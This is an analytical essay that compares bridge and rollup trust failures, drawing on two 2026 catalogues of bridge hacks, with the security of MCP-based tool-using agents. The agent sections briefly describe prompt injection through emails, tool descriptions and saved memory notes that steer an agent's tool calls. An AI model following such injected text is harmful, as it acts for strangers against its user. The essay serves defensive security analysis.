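# Trust boundary failures in blockchain bridges as a guide to securing tool-using AI agents

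## How bridges, rollups and AI agents act on outside reports

A blockchain bridge is a system that releases or creates assets on one blockchain because of an event on another. A tool-using AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling software tools and acting on their results, to do tasks such as answering mail, writing code or booking travel. Both act on reports about things they cannot inspect directly. A bridge releases tokens because it receives a message that someone has made a deposit on another chain, and an agent moves a meeting because a mail server returns an email in which someone requests the change.

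An outside report enters at a trust boundary, a point where a system takes in data or instructions from a party it does not control. *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges* (Samiha, Rahman and Mukta, 2026) counts 48 attacks on bridges between January 2022 and August 2026, with losses of $2.676 billion. In its analysis, every attack broke a "trust assumption", a condition the bridge relied on to authorise a transfer, such as the authenticity of an event or the control of a key.

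### A transfer through a lock-and-mint bridge

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, called nodes, which follow common rules to decide which transactions count and in what order. Many chains also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that can hold assets. A contract on Ethereum can look up balances on Ethereum, but it has no built-in way to look up what happened on another chain, so someone has to report those events to it.

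Suppose Alice has 10 tokens on a source chain and wants to use them on a destination chain. She controls her tokens with a private key, a secret number needed to produce her digital signatures. Anyone can check those signatures with the matching public key. The chain treats an instruction with a valid signature as hers, so a thief who copies the private key can also give instructions in her name.

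Alice signs a transaction that sends 10 tokens to the bridge's contract on the source chain. The contract checks the request, locks the tokens and emits an event, a log entry that lists the sender, recipient, amount and destination chain. The contract takes requests from strangers, so this step already involves a trust boundary. It is the easiest one to guard because everything the contract needs to check, including whether Alice has 10 tokens and whether they arrived, is on the same ledger.

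The next step happens off the chain. Every bridge needs at least one verifier, a party or program that must approve a message before the bridge accepts it. The verifier's servers watch the source chain for events like Alice's, usually through RPC (remote procedure call) nodes, which are servers that run blockchain software and answer queries about the state of a chain. After a large theft, LayerZero Labs, the company behind a cross-chain messaging protocol, wrote the *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), which describes a verifier that used both its own RPC nodes and an outside provider's. The transfer crosses a second boundary here, because even when thousands of nodes agree on the ledger, a single server can still give a wrong answer about it.

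The verifier also has to wait, because a recent block can still drop out of the ledger, along with Alice's deposit, if the network settles on a different version of the latest history. Finality is the point after which participants treat an event as irreversible. Reaching it on Ethereum takes more than 13 minutes, because the chain has to process votes representing at least two-thirds of the stake, the currency that voting nodes put up as security. Ben Edgington describes a faster rule that would confirm a block in about 13 seconds when the network runs smoothly. The rule does not tolerate network delays and has no economic security behind it, so in bad conditions it falls back to waiting for finality. A bridge that acts before finality serves its users faster but risks minting tokens against a deposit that later disappears.

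Once the event is final, the verifier signs an attestation, a statement that the event happened on the source chain. A single key could sign it, but many bridges use a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its keys sign. In a 5-of-9 multisig, a thief would need five of the nine keys to forge an attestation. LayerZero Labs says the most common design among its protocol's verifiers is a signing committee of this kind. Each server observes the source chain and signs a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes.

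A relayer then carries the attestation to the destination chain. The relayer need not have much power. In LayerZero Labs' own verifier, only the signing servers hold the signing keys, so an attacker who took over the relaying account could not forge an attestation. The attacker could still delay messages and take or redirect the operator's fees.

A contract on the destination chain checks what the relayer has delivered. In the committee design, it checks that enough registered signers have signed. In LayerZero's protocol, the application on the destination chain also rejects any message that doesn't come from the counterpart its owner registered in advance. Other bridges replace the committee with a contract that checks the source chain's block headers, or with a cryptographic proof. Ethereum's public documentation page *Bridges* calls a bridge "trusted" if it depends on an outside set of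 verifiers and "trustless" if it depends only on the two chains and their own validators. The term "trustless" slightly overstates things, since either kind of bridge can have a bug in its contracts.

This check is the central trust boundary of a bridge, but it shows only that someone signed the statement with the right keys. Trusting that Alice deposited 10 tokens also means relying on the RPC nodes, the wait for finality and the safekeeping of the keys, none of which the destination contract can examine.

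If the check succeeds, the bridge mints 10 wrapped tokens for Alice, each of which stands for one locked token on the source chain. To get the originals back, she burns the wrapped tokens, the verifier attests to the burn, and the contract on the source chain releases the locked tokens. Samiha and colleagues say a bridge should mint or release assets only when a matching, genuine action has occurred on the other chain. A breach of this rule hurts other token holders. If the bridge holds 10,000 locked tokens against 10,000 wrapped ones, and a false report causes it to mint another 1,000, then 11,000 wrapped tokens are backed by only 10,000 locked ones, and the last holders to redeem get nothing.

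The contracts themselves can change. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Users call a proxy contract, whose address stays the same, and the proxy forwards each call to a second contract that contains the actual logic. To upgrade the system, the developers point the proxy at new logic. This lets them repair bugs, but it also lets anyone who gains control of the upgrade key remove a check. Some contracts have no such mechanism. Nobody, including the company, can upgrade or pause LayerZero's core message contract, so nobody can repair it in place either.

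Samiha and colleagues divide a bridge into four processing stages (deposit, relay, verification and execution) and a fifth domain, governance and operations, that can alter all the others. The fifth domain includes keys and upgrade rights, as well as websites, cloud servers and the systems that build the software.

### How a rollup reports its state to a base chain

A rollup is a chain that runs transactions separately and relies on a base chain to settle them. Rollups exist to take work off Ethereum, which processes only a few dozen transactions a second on its own. They also contain a bridge, which lets users lock assets in a contract on the base chain, receive equivalent tokens on the rollup, and burn those tokens to leave. The contract must therefore release assets according to who owns what on the rollup, even though it has not run the rollup's transactions.

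An operator called a sequencer collects users' transactions, puts them in order and compresses them into a batch. It posts the batch to Ethereum, often in "blobs", a cheap data format that nodes can delete after about 18 days. At intervals the operator also posts a state root, which Optimism (2026), the developer of widely used rollup software, calls a "cryptographic fingerprint" of the rollup's current state. To compute the root, the operator hashes the accounts, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. These hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last one is the root. A change to any balance changes the root, and a short list of hashes from the tree, called a Merkle proof, is enough to show that a given account or transaction is in the tree.

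When the operator submits a new root, it also submits the old one, which the contract compares with the root it has stored. A match shows that the update starts from the right balances, but the new balances could still be fraudulent. An operator could start from the correct balances, credit itself with everyone's money and correctly compute the root of the result. The rollup's main trust boundary is the point where the base chain receives a root from an operator it does not control, and there are two established ways to guard it.

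Optimistic rollups accept the root provisionally and give others time to object. According to Ethereum's documentation page *Optimistic Rollups*, challengers have roughly seven days; on Arbitrum One, a large optimistic rollup, they typically have 6.4 days. A challenger reruns the transactions from the published batch and starts a dispute if the result differs. In the more efficient schemes, the two sides narrow the dispute to one step before Ethereum reruns anything. The operator splits the disputed computation in half, the challenger picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this until one step remains. A computation of a million steps needs about 20 rounds. The contract on Ethereum then runs the remaining step to determine who was right. An operator that loses forfeits a deposit, part of which goes to the challenger.

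In principle, one honest challenger is enough to keep an optimistic rollup correct. But Ishmaev and colleagues report that many current optimistic rollups accept challenges only from a list of approved parties, so the honest challenger must be on that list.

Validity-proof rollups, also called zero-knowledge or ZK rollups, require a proof before a new root takes effect. The page *Zero-knowledge rollups* in the same documentation gives the example of Alice sending 10 tokens to Bob. The operator must prove that both accounts exist under the old root, that Alice has enough tokens, that the transaction matches her public key, and that the new root follows from taking 10 from her balance and adding 10 to his. One compact proof covers the whole batch. A contract on Ethereum checks it against the old root, the new root and the batch's data, and accepts the new root only if the check succeeds.

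The difference matters most when a user withdraws funds. On either kind of rollup, she burns her tokens, waits for a batch to include the burn, and presents a Merkle proof to the contract on Ethereum. On an optimistic rollup, she must also wait for the challenge period to end, unless she pays a fee to a liquidity provider who checks the rollup independently and advances the money. A validity-proof rollup can release the funds as soon as the contract has verified the proof for the batch. This distinction may become less clear. Base, a rollup that currently lets any user challenge a claim about its state, has announced plans for "multiproofs", partly to speed up withdrawals.

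A validity proof is a much stronger check than a committee's signature because it tests the computation itself rather than relying on someone's word. But it checks only the computation, so an operator can still leave out a user's transactions or go offline. Ishmaev and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if those who govern the rollup cannot bypass the verifying contract. They add that in most rollups a single trusted party, often the project's own team, handles sequencing, bridging and verification.

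### An agent that reads an email and updates a calendar

A language model without tools can only produce text. It can suggest a list of steps, but the user has to carry them out, for example by opening the calendar and sending the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool-using agent carries out those steps through software.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Dana's latest email about Thursday's meeting and move the meeting to the time she proposes. The application puts this request in the model's context window, the text the model can read at one time. The window also contains the developer's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model uses this text to produce a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In this case, the tool call is a search for messages from Dana.

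Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result, the text of Dana's email, to the context window. The model then runs again on the longer text. If the email proposes Friday at ten, the model should produce a call to the calendar tool with that time. The software adds the calendar tool's confirmation to the window, and the model writes a short reply to the user. An agent on a longer job repeats this loop, perhaps hundreds of times.

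Many applications add a memory, which is text that the software saves outside the model and reuses later. After the task, the software might record in a file or database that Dana prefers Fridays. A month later, it copies that note into a new context window, and the model reads it along with the rest of the context, which often no longer includes the original email.

Developers at first wrote a separate connection for every mail service and calendar. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for such connections. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

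The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work in MCP among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, and it coordinates the model. Servers offer tools. In the example, one server handles mail and another handles the calendar. The host creates a client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The full conversation stays with the host, and each server is supposed to receive only the information it needs. The calendar server receives the new meeting time but not Dana's email.

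Although the servers are separate from each other, their outputs enter the same context window, so text from the mail server can influence what the model sends to the calendar server. The NSA warns more generally that long-lived or overlapping context windows can leak or mix material across tasks.

An agent's first trust boundary comes before the model calls any tool, because the model chooses among tools by reading descriptions that each server supplies. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments it accepts. It may also carry annotations about its behaviour, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A description is the server author's claim about what the tool does, and the model usually cannot check it against the tool's code.

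Dana's email crosses boundaries too, first when the mail server accepts the message from whoever sent it, and again when the agent accepts the server's copy. Even if the server returns exactly what it received, the message may be false. It may also contain prompt injection, text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

The saved note about Dana crosses a trust boundary when the software writes it, because its content came from an outsider. It can do damage in a later session, when the model reads it as part of the application's own records. MCP offers no general protection against this. It covers the exchange of context, and the Model Context Protocol documentation leaves each application to manage that context after it arrives.

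At the last crossing, the agent is the outside party, and the calendar server receives a call from a client it does not control. The server can check that the client has permission to edit the calendar, but it cannot tell whether the user's request or a stranger's email led the model to make the call. The 2026 version of MCP no longer keeps sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls returns an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back in later calls. The specification advises servers with user authentication to check the caller's authorisation every time, because knowing the identifier does not prove a right to use it.

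### What the receiver can check

A bridge contract receives a message with a few fixed fields and runs the same code on it every time. A wrong number in the amount field cannot change the contract's rules. An agent, by contrast, receives open-ended text, and its model reads the user's instructions and Dana's email in the same context window. MCP lets a server publish a schema for its results, and the client should validate the results against it. This check would reject a meeting time that wasn't a valid time, but it would accept a well-formed time that Dana never proposed.

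MCP also does not provide anything like an attestation by default. According to the NSA, the protocol relies on encrypting the connection and does not verify the integrity of messages. The NSA recommends that implementers add signatures, expiry times and protection against replay, the reuse of a message that was valid once. These measures, familiar to bridge engineers, would leave the same gap as they do in a bridge, because a signature on a mail server's reply shows where the reply came from but not whether the email's contents are true.

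To address that remaining gap, the MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. However, the NSA quotes the protocol's own documentation as conceding that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". In the calendar example, a confirmation prompt that displays "move meeting to Friday at ten" would let the user catch a strange time. The prompt would help less if the user had not read Dana's email, and presumably they asked the agent because they hadn't.

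Samiha and colleagues write about bridges and the NSA writes about agents, but neither compares the two. Bridges and agents have similar structures, which is a reason to look for shared failures, but only published cases involving each can show whether these exist. Which of the failures that have drained bridges also occur when an agent takes in tool descriptions, results and memories? Do the remedies that work for bridges also work for agents?

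## What the catalogues of bridge hacks count as causes

Two teams published catalogues of bridge hacks in November 2026. In *Lessons Not Learned*, Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026) ask whether a bridge's code worked as written, while Samiha and colleagues ask which trust assumption the attacker broke. The teams studied many of the same thefts but grouped them differently, and in both catalogues a few very large thefts determine most of the percentages.

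### Code bugs and posture failures

Ahmadvand and colleagues list 72 incidents from June 2021 to July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. They had AI agents search hack databases and security firms' reports in two rounds, and checked every entry themselves. An incident counts if attackers took funds through a bridge, including through its website. The list also includes seven cases, entered at $0, in which someone found a flaw or stopped an attack before anyone lost money.

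The catalogue sorts incidents by whether the bridge's code worked as its developers intended. An incident is a code hack if a bug let the attacker do something the code should have refused, and a posture failure if the code worked but the keys, settings or infrastructure around it were unsafe.

Two thefts from early 2022 show the difference. At Wormhole, which lost $320 million, every signer's key stayed safe, but a bug in the signature check let the attacker mint tokens without valid signatures. At Ronin, which lost $540 million, the contract released funds on five valid signatures out of nine, as designed, and the attacker held five keys. A code audit could in principle have caught the Wormhole bug, but it would have found nothing wrong with Ronin's contract, because the fault lay in who held the keys.

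| Class | What the attackers did | Incidents | Loss ($M) | Incidents since 2023 | Loss since 2023 ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum compromise | Obtained enough signer keys to approve a release | 11 | 1,095.0 | 8 | 454 |
| Attester forgery | Got signers to approve a forged event | 7 | 317.6 | 4 | 296 |
| Admin-key compromise | Stole or misused a key that controls upgrades, funds or signers | 10 | 175.7 | 8 | 105 |
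| Website hijack | Took over the bridge's website | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **All posture failures** | | 29 | 1,588.5 | 20 | 855 |
| **Code bugs** | Exploited a fault in the code | 43 | 1,933.1 | 25 | 120 |
| **Total** | | 72 | 3,521.6 | 45 | 976 |

The last column adds up rounded entries from the catalogue's appendix.

Over the whole period, code bugs cost more than posture failures. The paper's headline figure, that posture failures account for 88% of losses, covers only the years since 2023. Including 2022 would lower it to about 54%, because that year brought several very large code hacks, including Wormhole and a $569 million theft from BNB Chain's bridge. The paper also stresses that all 20 posture failures since 2023 repeat a kind seen by 2022, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because the paper recognises only four kinds.

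Code and posture failures are hardest to tell apart in software that runs off the chain. Ahmadvand and colleagues class a bug in signing software as a code failure, but they class a relayer's acceptance of a forged event as a posture failure, because the choice of which events count is part of the setup. In 2021, THORChain's software identified an incoming token by its symbol and credited a fake "ETH" as real. Ahmadvand and colleagues call this a posture failure, though many programmers would call it a bug.

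Signing software produces the opposite problem. At Anyswap in 2021 and THORChain in 2026, attackers reconstructed keys by exploiting flaws in how the software produced signatures. The paper's appendix lists both thefts as key compromises, but its main table counts them as code bugs. Gravity Bridge is classified the same way, although nobody has documented how the attackers got its keys. These choices have little effect on each category's share of the losses. The paper reports that posture still accounts for 87% of losses since 2023 if failures of off-chain software count as code.

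They also found that in 21 of the 29 posture failures, which caused $1,339 million in losses, public data on the chain showed the weakness before the attack, for instance a single key that could upgrade the bridge. The other eight weaknesses were off the chain, in relay software, key storage or a website. However, they chose their warning signs by studying these same hacks and had no comparison group of bridges that had not been robbed, so it is unclear how many sound bridges would show the same signs.

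### Six attack patterns in five parts of a bridge

Samiha and colleagues began with 60 candidate incidents. They removed five that fell outside the study period, which begins in 2022, and seven that were out of scope, leaving the 48 attacks mentioned earlier. They value each loss in dollars at the time of the attack, before any recoveries, and take the lower figure where sources give a range. They assign each incident to one of six patterns.

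| Pattern | What happened | Incidents | Loss ($M) | Share of losses | Median loss ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof forgery | The verifier accepted forged or invalid evidence | 13 | 1,233.4 | 46.1% | 7.00 |
| Credential seizure | The attacker obtained genuine keys and used them | 13 | 1,072.3 | 40.1% | 10.70 |
| Logic exploitation | The attacker used a contract flaw outside verification | 9 | 270.4 | 10.1% | 3.30 |
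| Event injection | A genuine signal reported a deposit or burn that never happened or had no funds behind it | 7 | 90.5 | 3.4% | 1.30 |
| Economic-state manipulation | The attacker distorted a price, balance or stake that the bridge trusted | 3 | 4.6 | 0.2% | 1.65 |
| Infrastructure hijacking | The attacker took over hosting, domain names or build systems | 3 | 4.3 | 0.2% | 0.32 |
| **Total** | | 48 | 2,675.6 | 100% | 4.25 |

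The authors also record which of their five functional domains contained the broken trust boundary.

| Domain | Incidents | Loss ($M) | Median loss ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | 5 | 84.7 | 0.20 |
| Relay | 3 | 6.9 | 1.30 |
| Verification | 15 | 1,435.4 | 7.54 |
| Execution | 9 | 72.0 | 2.40 |
| Governance and operations | 16 | 1,076.7 | 5.97 |

Verification and governance together account for 93.9% of the losses, partly because of how the domains are defined. Every proof forgery counts as a verification failure, and every theft with stolen credentials goes under governance and operations, even if the thief then uses the keys to approve a transfer. The domains are therefore most informative for logic exploitations and event injections, which can occur in more than one part of a bridge.

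### Why the totals differ

The two totals differ by $846 million. About $645 million of the difference comes from 2021, which Samiha and colleagues leave out, and a single theft from Poly Network accounts for $611 million of that.

Scope explains some of the remaining difference. Samiha and colleagues include only incidents with a realised loss, so they omit rescues and near misses, which affects their incident count but not their total losses. They also exclude attacks on exchanges and custodial platforms. Ahmadvand and colleagues include a $200 million theft from Mixin Network in September 2023. Samiha and colleagues cannot have counted it, because their total for that year is $213.4 million, of which $126 million came from a bridge called Multichain.

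Ahmadvand and colleagues' list has gaps too. It omits a $47.5 million theft in 2026 from a bridge called Messina, which Samiha and colleagues include and attribute to a coding flaw. Adding the theft to the list as a code bug would lower posture's share of losses since 2023 from 88% to about 84%.

Even when the teams include the same theft, they may report different losses. Samiha and colleagues put Ronin's loss at $625 million, $85 million more than Ahmadvand and colleagues do. DefiLlama, a public tracker of cryptocurrency data, listed a third total, $3.692 billion in bridge thefts, as of 22 November 2026.

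Both teams give each incident a single label, which avoids double counting but hides the other causes when an attack had more than one. At Force Bridge in 2025, malicious code in the deployment system gave the attackers the validators' keys. Samiha and colleagues call this infrastructure hijacking, based on how the attackers got in, while Ahmadvand and colleagues call it quorum compromise, based on what the attackers gained. That same year, Shibarium kept 10 of its 12 validator keys in one cloud account, and the attacker also briefly borrowed stake to meet the signing threshold. Ahmadvand and colleagues again chose quorum compromise, but Samiha and colleagues chose economic-state manipulation.

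Ahmadvand and colleagues give some idea of how common such overlaps are. In addition to the single label, they flag four kinds of fatal weakness in the posture failures: too few independent signers, badly protected control keys, missing backing and unreliable source data. They record 41 of these weaknesses across 28 incidents.

### KelpDAO under two labels

The hardest case to classify is also the largest theft since 2022. In April 2026, attackers took $292 million from the bridge for KelpDAO's rsETH token after feeding false data to the only verifier whose approval the bridge required.

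Ahmadvand and colleagues classify the hack as a posture failure. The contracts had passed repeated audits and worked as written, and anyone could have seen on the chain that the bridge required only one verifier. Samiha and colleagues classify it as proof forgery. They considered infrastructure hijacking, since the attackers compromised an off-chain system, but chose proof forgery because that system did the verifying.

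These labels are compatible, since "posture" describes why the bridge was weak and "proof forgery" describes how the attacker got through. But they suggest different repairs. Someone who reads "proof forgery" might look for a flaw in the code that checks proofs, when the more obvious repair is to require a second, independent verifier.

A third label, event injection, also seems to fit, because the verifier gave a genuine approval to a report of something that had not happened. Samiha and colleagues do not list it as an alternative, and their rules seem to depend on whether the deception reached the verifier itself or only the signal it was reading. For a comparison with agents, "genuine approval of a false report" is probably the more useful description.

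The choice of label matters because the KelpDAO theft was so large. If Samiha and colleagues had labelled it infrastructure hijacking, that pattern's share of losses would have risen from 0.2% to about 11%, and proof forgery's would have fallen from 46% to 35%. On the other list, posture's share since 2023 is 82% without KelpDAO and would be about 58% if the theft counted as a code bug, though neither team argues that it should.

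### How much depends on a few thefts

The ten largest incidents in Samiha and colleagues' data account for 92.4% of the losses. The mean loss is $55.7 million and the median is $4.25 million. The median across Ahmadvand and colleagues' 72 incidents is also about $4.25 million, so the typical loss from a bridge hack is similar in both lists.

Removing Ronin from Samiha and colleagues' data cuts credential seizure from 40.1% of losses to about 21.8% and raises proof forgery to about 60%. Removing the three largest proof forgeries instead (BNB Chain, Wormhole and KelpDAO) cuts proof forgery to 3.3% and raises credential seizure to 71.9%. The data are therefore not enough to tell which of the two causes greater losses. Each accounts for 13 incidents. The median loss is higher for credential seizure, at $10.7 million against $7.0 million, which is some evidence that stolen keys tend to cost more,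 but 13 incidents is a small sample.

Ahmadvand and colleagues' 88% is just as fragile. The five thefts since 2023 that each exceeded $80 million (KelpDAO, Mixin, Multichain, HECO and Orbit) were all posture failures. Without them, the share of losses from posture failures falls to about 36%. Median losses since 2023 were similar, at about $4.4 million for posture failures and $3.3 million for code bugs.

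The large thefts still matter, because users lost that money and a bridge operator should worry most about the failures that can empty the bridge. But the evidence that posture failures cause most losses comes from essentially five events. There is better evidence that posture failures are common, since they make up 20 of the 45 incidents since 2023.

The counts also do not show that attacks are becoming more frequent. Samiha and colleagues record 19 incidents in the first eight months of 2026, more than in any earlier full year, but they do not know how many bridges were operating or how much money those bridges held.

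### Who did the sorting

Classifying a hack takes judgement, and neither team had people classify the incidents independently. In Samiha and colleagues' study, one author classified each incident, a second checked the result, and they discussed any disagreements. The team reports no agreement score because the second author had seen the first one's answer. They also derived the six patterns from the same incidents they then classified, so a close fit was to be expected.

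As a partial remedy, they tried all 64 combinations of labels for the six incidents they found most ambiguous. Proof forgery and credential seizure remained the two most frequent patterns in every combination, and together accounted for between 75.3% and 93.5% of losses. The low end of that range is due to KelpDAO alone. This test cannot detect labeling errors in the 42 incidents they considered clear.

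Ahmadvand and colleagues have a stake in how losses are divided between posture and code bugs. All three authors work at the Monad Foundation, and their software assesses bridges for tokens on the Monad blockchain. Their paper proposes a scoring system that covers posture but not code bugs, so the more losses they attribute to posture, the more useful the system looks. There is no sign that they skewed the figures, and they list every incident with its loss and label, so anyone can recalculate the totals.

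Both teams also depend on what victims and investigators publish, so the cause can remain uncertain. In November 2026, an attacker took about $304,500 from a bridge run by Ankr, using five altered receipts that carried valid signatures from the bridge's trusted signer. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, lists the cause as a smart contract vulnerability because the contract did not check the receipts against events on the source chain. DefiLlama lists it as message spoofing and notes that investigators do not yet know where the signatures came from. If someone stole the signing key, the theft would look more like credential seizure.

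### Earlier taxonomies

Researchers had been sorting bridge hacks for several years before these catalogues, mostly in surveys titled *SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge". In one, Lee, Murashkin and colleagues (2022) sorted attacks by the component targeted: the contract that holds deposits, the contract that issues tokens on the other chain, the messenger between them, or the token's own interface. In another, Belenkov, Callens and colleagues (2023) extended that review and observed that multiple hacks resulted from poor information technology practices rather than faults in on-chain code, which is close to the idea of a posture failure.

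*SoK* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides 31 attacks into ten types of vulnerability and puts 17 of the attacks under "permission issues". That category includes failures of both posture and code, such as Ronin's stolen keys and Wormhole's faulty signature check. For a flaw in Polygon's Plasma bridge, *SoK* lists a loss of $850 million and Ahmadvand and colleagues list $0. Nobody lost money in that case, because well-meaning hackers rescued it.

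The older survey also helps explain why the new catalogues give losses of both $66 million and $0.32 million for a bridge called EVODeFi. Zhang and colleagues date a website phishing attack on EVODeFi to March 2022. Ahmadvand and colleagues list a June 2022 incident and blame the bridge's operator for taking the deposits. The two figures probably describe different events.

Two later surveys put more emphasis on keys. Notland, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, linked 34 exploits to 13 components and eight design flaws, and found that leaked private keys caused almost half of the exploits. Their count includes four failed attempts or known bugs. Augusto, Belchior and colleagues, in *SoK*, examined 18 hacks and found that 65.8% of the stolen funds came from projects that relied on a closed group of intermediaries with poorly secured keys.

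Most of these studies agree that key management is a leading cause of loss. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be, because the researchers read many of the same public reports and some of them worked together. Four people co-wrote both the Lee and Belenkov surveys, and Lee and colleagues thank Mohsen Ahmadvand, then a colleague at the security firm Quantstamp.

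### Five failures to look for in agents

Some of the failures most relevant to agents cut across the catalogues' labels. The following sections take up five:

- A check accepts a message that it should reject, as Wormhole's did. Most of the 13 proof forgeries belong here.
- A verifier gives genuine approval to a false report. KelpDAO is the largest example, and the seven event injections are similar.
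- Two components act on records of the same facts that no longer agree, which is called state desynchronisation. Neither team has a class for this, though some cases, such as a bridge paying the same claim twice, appear under logic exploitation.
- Someone misuses a privileged key. Ahmadvand and colleagues count 21 such incidents under quorum and admin-key compromise, and Samiha and colleagues count 13 under credential seizure.
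- Someone changes code or settings that others already trust. This has no class of its own either. At GriffinAI, a thief used a stolen key to replace the trusted counterpart on another chain, after which the bridge accepted forged messages, and Samiha and colleagues filed the case under proof forgery.

Rate limits and emergency stops belong to none of these classes, because they can cap a loss from almost any of them.

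## How bridges check messages, and how the checks have failed

Asking whether a bridge message is "valid" lumps together at least five questions, each of which needs its own answer.

| Question | What it means for Alice's transfer of 10 tokens |
|---|---|
| Who sent this? | The message must come from the verifier the bridge relies on |
| Was it altered? | The amount must still be 10 and the recipient still Alice |
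| Is it meant for this destination? | The message must name this chain and this contract |
| Has it been used before? | The contract must not have paid out on the same message already |
| May the sender ask for this? | A deposit of 10 tokens must not release 10,000, or change who controls the bridge |

A message that passes one of these tests can still fail the others. Suppose the verifier signs Alice's message and a relayer delivers it twice. The second copy has the same genuine signature and contents as the first, so the contract will pay twice unless it records which messages it has already paid. A genuine record can also be used in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues describe how an attacker gained control of a vault at Poly Network by getting a transaction recorded on one chain to run on another.

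The last question is easy to neglect because cryptography does not answer it. In May 2026, an attacker used the bridge between Verus and Ethereum to deposit about one cent's worth of Verus's currency and request an estimated $11.58 million in other assets in the same transfer. Neither side of the bridge checked that the payout matched the deposit. The attack exploited no cryptographic flaw, according to *Explained*, an analysis by the blockchain security company Halborn.

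### Checking signatures

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the 30 bridges holding the most money in August 2023 relied on outside validators to vouch for messages. Validators usually do this by signing. The signer's software hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. The contract then runs a calculation on the message, the signature and the public key, which succeeds only if someone with the private key signed that exact message. If anyone changes the amount from 10 to 1,000 on the way, the hash changes and the calculation fails. This check is therefore enough to answer the first two questions in the table.

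For a committee, the contract repeats the calculation for each signature, ignores signers not on its list, counts each remaining signer only once, and compares the total with the threshold. Some bridges instead use multi-party computation, in which the validators jointly create one key and the contract checks one signature.

Developers can put the destination and a serial number inside the signed message, so that nobody can change them without invalidating the signature. The receiving contract still has to check the destination against its own identity and the serial number against its records. If a message is addressed to chain B and a contract on chain C doesn't check the destination, that contract will accept the signature as well.

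### Checking that a record is in a Merkle tree

Other bridges check messages against the source chain's data. The destination contract acts as a light client, following the source chain's block headers without storing the whole chain. Each header contains a Merkle root that commits to a large set of records, as a rollup's state root does. Anyone who wants the contract to act on a record must prove that the root covers it.

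In a tree with four records, A, B, C and D, the source chain hashes each record, then hashes the results for A and B together, and does the same for C and D. Hashing those two results together gives the root. To prove that C is in the tree, a relayer supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The contract hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and compares the outcome with the root it already holds. It can do this without receiving A, B or D. For a tree with a million records, the relayer needs to supply only about 20 hashes.

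A forger would need a false record that leads to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to find one for a modern hash function. But this protection depends on the contract doing the calculation properly. The calculation has to include the record, and the record's stated position has to exist in the tree. The attackers of BNB Token Hub and Hyperbridge found inputs for which the code left out something necessary, so they did not have to break a hash function.

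Even a correct Merkle proof shows only that the source chain recorded something. The contract must still check what the record entitles its holder to receive and whether it has already paid out on that record.

### Checking a computation with a validity proof

With a validity proof, the prover makes the broader claim that a given program, run on given public inputs, produced a given public output, as the blockchain security firm OtterSec (2026) explains. The verifier checks a set of algebraic constraints, which takes much less work than rerunning the program.

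Roughly, the prover writes out the intermediate values of the computation as a long table and encodes the columns as polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. The program's rules become equations between these polynomials. The prover first commits to the polynomials so that it can't change them later. The verifier then tests the equations at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and there are about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, a false equation has less than a one in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing.

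That figure assumes the prover could not pick its values after learning the random point. OtterSec says the "usual suspects" when this assumption fails are values that the prover supplies and the verifier uses in its equations. Its *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) describes an example from the Dusk network, which used a popular proof system called PLONK. The verifier accepted four values from the prover without checking them against commitments it already held. A dishonest prover could therefore have proved false statements and created unlimited amounts of Dusk's currency.

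Engineers call this a soundness bug. zkSecurity, another security firm, describes one in Jolt, a proof system from the investment firm a16z. The fix was to compare a claimed value with the real one before using it. In both systems the mathematical design was sound, but the software skipped a comparison that the design required.

Bridges can use validity proofs so that their contracts don't have to follow another chain directly. In a system that OpenZeppelin (2025) audited, an off-chain program follows Ethereum's consensus, and a contract on the destination chain checks only a short proof that the program ran correctly. The proof can also show that a particular Ethereum contract held a particular value at a given block. The contract does far less work, but every message depends on the software that checks the proof.

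### Wormhole, February 2022

Wormhole carries assets between Ethereum, Solana and other chains, and a group of validators called Guardians signs its messages. According to the security firm BlockSec, minting 120,000 wrapped ether on Solana should have required a signed message confirming that someone had locked 120,000 ether on Ethereum. On 2 February 2022, an attacker minted the tokens without that message.

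Wormhole's program on Solana relied on a separate signature-checking step earlier in the same transaction. It read about that step in a system account that lists the transaction's instructions, but the user told the program which account to read. According to Kudelski Security's *Quick Analysis of the Wormhole attack* (2022), the program never confirmed that this was the real system account, so the attacker could supply a fake one. The program then marked the signatures as valid and correctly compared their number with a threshold of more than two-thirds of the Guardians.

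The bridge did ask who had sent the message, but it did not ask who had supplied the evidence that the signatures were good.

Kudelski Security puts the loss at $324 million. Four minutes after minting the tokens, the attacker used them to withdraw 80,000 ether on Ethereum. Fortune (2022) reported that the trading firm Jump, whose crypto division helped develop Wormhole, refunded all the losses almost immediately.

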